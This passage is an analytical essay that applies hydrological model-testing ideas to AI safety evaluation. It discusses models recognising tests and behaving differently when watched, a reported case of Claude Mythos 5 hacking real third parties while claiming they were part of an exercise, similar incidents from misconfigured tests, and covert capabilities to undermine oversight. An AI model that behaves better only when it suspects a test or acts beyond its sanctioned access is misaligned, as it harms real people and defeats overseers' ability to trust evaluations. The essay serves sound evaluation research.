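Without an answer key, fixed thresholds like the 2007 hydrological ratings don't work, at least for audit scores. Splitting errors into components is also less useful, because nobody can measure a consistent bias without a target. Baselines become more valuable, because an evaluator can run an always-refuse policy through the audit tool without knowing any right answers.

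### Models that recognise a test

In 96% of its runs on one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) figure reported in 凤凰网's Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The institute's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), says that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

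Anthropic measures something narrower. For each transcript in its automated audit, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity looks for signs that the model is treating the situation as a test. A judge then grades the evidence from 1 to 10. A grade of 6 or more means that this awareness shaped a choice the model made. These are the shares of transcripts at 6 or above, as quoted by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*:

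| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The 96% and the 43% are compatible because they count different things. The first counts runs of a single test in which the model considered the possibility, and the second counts audit transcripts in which awareness affected what it did. The review *EvalSafetyGap* recommends stating the conditions, denominators and scoring procedures behind any such claim, and a reader who saw only these percentages would misread them. cheema also finds Anthropic's wording on prevalence confusing, but has a more serious complaint, that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour.

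Without that estimate, a failure rate can mean many things. Call the measured rate $m$ and the share of runs in which the model recognises the test $a$. Then

$$m = a f_{\text{recognised}}+(1-a)f_{\text{other}}$$

where the two $f$ terms are the failure rates in runs where the model does and doesn't recognise the test. Suppose that the other runs are a fair sample of its behaviour in real use, and that the measured rate is 1%. If the model never fails when it recognises a test, all the failures come from the other runs, and the real rate is $m/(1-a)$. If it fails only when it recognises a test, the real rate is zero.

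| Share of runs recognised | Lowest possible real rate | Highest possible real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0% | 1.5% |
| 43% | 0% | 1.8% |
| 96% | 0% | 25% |

Moderate test recognition does limited damage to the score, but near-universal recognition leaves it almost meaningless. The last row is a worst case for the AISI test, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for that consistency.

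There is a recent case of a model behaving worse when it suspected a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI researchers then rebuilt the situation as a simulation. There, as in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the exercise (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

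Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the model attacked only because it did not know the people were real. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. I expect developers to resist this. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) passes on a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress that earlier hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, and later walked that back.

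Comparing two models doesn't solve this problem, although it does help when a judge is too harsh. Suppose two models each fail in 5% of runs when they don't recognise a test and never when they do. The older one recognises 32% of tests and the newer one 43%. Their measured failure rates are 3.4% and 2.9%, so the newer model looks about 16% safer even though it fails just as often when it doesn't recognise a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar dispute between AISI and Anthropic. They agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models did better because of training or because they recognised the evaluation.

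If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, no calculation on its test scores can correct for that. More runs only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves under test. Splitting the error into consistent and erratic parts doesn't help either, since a model that reliably behaves well whenever it suspects a test has no error of either kind in those runs. Separate scores for deception, sabotage and other behaviors may each be off by a different amount.

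The hydrological lessons about averaging and sampling still apply to AI models, but much more weakly than to rivers. Changing one thing at a time becomes more useful. For example, an evaluator can write two versions of a scenario that differ only in how artificial they look and compare the failure rates. Anthropic could also publish failure rates separately for transcripts above and below its grade of 6. That would take little work, but it might mislead, because the most extreme scenarios are probably both the easiest to recognise and the most tempting.

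### Calibrating in wet years, testing in dry ones

Holding back some years of a flow record shows how well a model does in years like those it was calibrated on. The hydrologist Vít Klemeš thought this was too easy a test for a model meant for a different climate, and in 1986 he proposed the differential split-sample test, which sorts the record by climate instead of by date. For a drier future, the modeller calibrates the model on wet years and evaluates it on dry ones, and for a wetter future does the reverse.

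Two invented models show what the test can detect. Model P assumes that 40% of the rain reaches the river. Model Q assumes that the first 500 mm of each year's rain evaporates and 80% of the rest reaches the river.

| | Rain | Observed flow | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet years | 1,000 mm | 400 mm | 400 mm | 400 mm |
| Dry years | 700 mm | 150 mm | 280 mm | 160 mm |

Both models fit the wet years exactly and would fit any held-out wet year of the same kind. In the dry years, Model P simulates 87% too much water, so a city that planned its reservoirs with it would run short.

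For an AI system, the "wet years" are whatever conditions the tests share and real use lacks, such as short task length. Suppose a model fails 5% of tasks that take five steps. It may fail about 5% of tasks of any length, or about 1% of the time at each step, which also gives 5% over five steps. On fifty-step tasks, the failure rate would be 5% in the first case and 39% in the second. An evaluator with only short tasks can't tell which case applies, however many of those tasks are held back. The equivalent of the Klemeš test is to settle the prompts, the judge's instructions and the forecast on short tasks, then check the forecast on long ones.

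Test conditions can differ from real use in ways that overstate or understate a model's risks. The institute ran Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the Fable version. A hacking test on the model without safeguards probably overstates what the public could get from Fable, while a test made up of short, tidy scenarios may understate other failures.

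Evaluators are sometimes wrong about the conditions of their own test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, separate from the AISI one, in which Claude models got into the systems of real third parties. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anyone scoring these runs as simulations would have recorded real damage as behaviour in a sealed test.

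Klemeš also proposed a test for models meant for rivers without gauges, in which the modeller calibrates on one river and evaluates on a similar one. AI developers similarly extrapolate from one generation of models to the next. One supporting claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the newer ones. This claim is reasonable and testable. Anthropic could use what it knows about one generation to predict the rate of each kind of failure in the next, then publish how far off the predictions were. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, in which case such predictions would fail.

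The comparison with rivers holds up best here, and the lesson matters even more for AI because the gap between testing and use is often wider than the gap between wet and dry years. In both fields, though, the test may not cover future conditions. The longest tasks in a test may be shorter than those customers set next year, just as the driest years on record may be wetter than future ones. Unlike a hydrologist planning for 2080, an AI developer has a record of real use that grows every day, but the failures in it are useful only if somebody notices them.

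### When one failure outweighs thousands of successes

NSE penalises a simulation that is 20 units too high as much as one that is 20 too low. A dam engineer wouldn't, because an underestimated flood can destroy the dam, so errors of the same size can do unequal harm in hydrology as well as in AI. The usual fit scores don't account for this, but it causes little trouble because most people use flow models for decisions in which frequent small errors matter most. Conventional river models also repeat their errors exactly, so a modeller can rerun a day that the model got wrong and study it.

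With an AI agent, a single act may matter more than everything else in the record. Suppose each successful task is worth 1 and each disastrous act is worth −100,000. Over a million tasks, a model that commits one such act has a net value of about 900,000, while a model that commits a hundred has a net value of about −9 million. Their success rates are 99.9999% and 99.99%. A test of 1,000 attempts with no failures is compatible with both, since it can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%.

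Even the rate of known incidents depends on the denominator. After finding the four incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for others as serious and found none.

| Transcripts counted | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 481 million in the wide scan | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
| About 141,000 from cyber evaluations with possible internet access | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| AISI's 43 runs of one exercise, Mythos 5 only | 9 | 1 in 5 |

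The rows cover different models and kinds of action, and Anthropic ran the wide scan to find incidents rather than to estimate a rate. Most of those 481 million transcripts probably gave the models no chance to break into anything. Still, someone could truthfully quote the first row to reassure people. The first, narrower search had also missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which included the fourth incident.

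These few cases changed Anthropic's conclusions, which an average over millions of transcripts could not have done. In September, Anthropic wrote that it now considered the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low rather than very low, because recent disclosures about cyber evaluations had made it less certain.

The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* works through the 186-page risk report and identifies one claim as central to the report's judgment of "low". Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that is supposed to catch them. If that is true, not having seen severe misalignment is good evidence that there is little of it, but otherwise it is much weaker evidence.

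We can easily calculate how much less. Suppose we put the chance of severe hidden misalignment at 10% before the developer runs its checks. Suppose also that the checks never raise a false alarm, and that they find nothing.

| Chance that the checks would catch it | Chance of misalignment after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

The measured rate of severe misalignment is zero in all three rows. The conclusion still differs by a factor of about 16, entirely because of a number that isn't in the test result.

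METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

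Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

A judgement that rests on limited capability has to be made again for each stronger model. In November, Anthropic kept the rating at low for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed, but complained that decisions about whether a new model crosses one of Anthropic's risk thresholds are ultimately "a function of vibes". That is harsh, but no formula converts an audit score into a probability of catastrophe, however well someone has split or resampled the score.

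Hydrologists' habit of summarising performance by an average therefore doesn't carry over to severe failures in AI models. Their practice of checking a test against models with known faults is still useful, and it matters more here because it can help estimate the number missing from the table above. A developer can have a model commit planted violations, without telling the monitoring team which runs contain them, and count how many the monitors catch. The result would still be an optimistic estimate, since a planted violation is probably easier to find than one a capable model is trying to hide.
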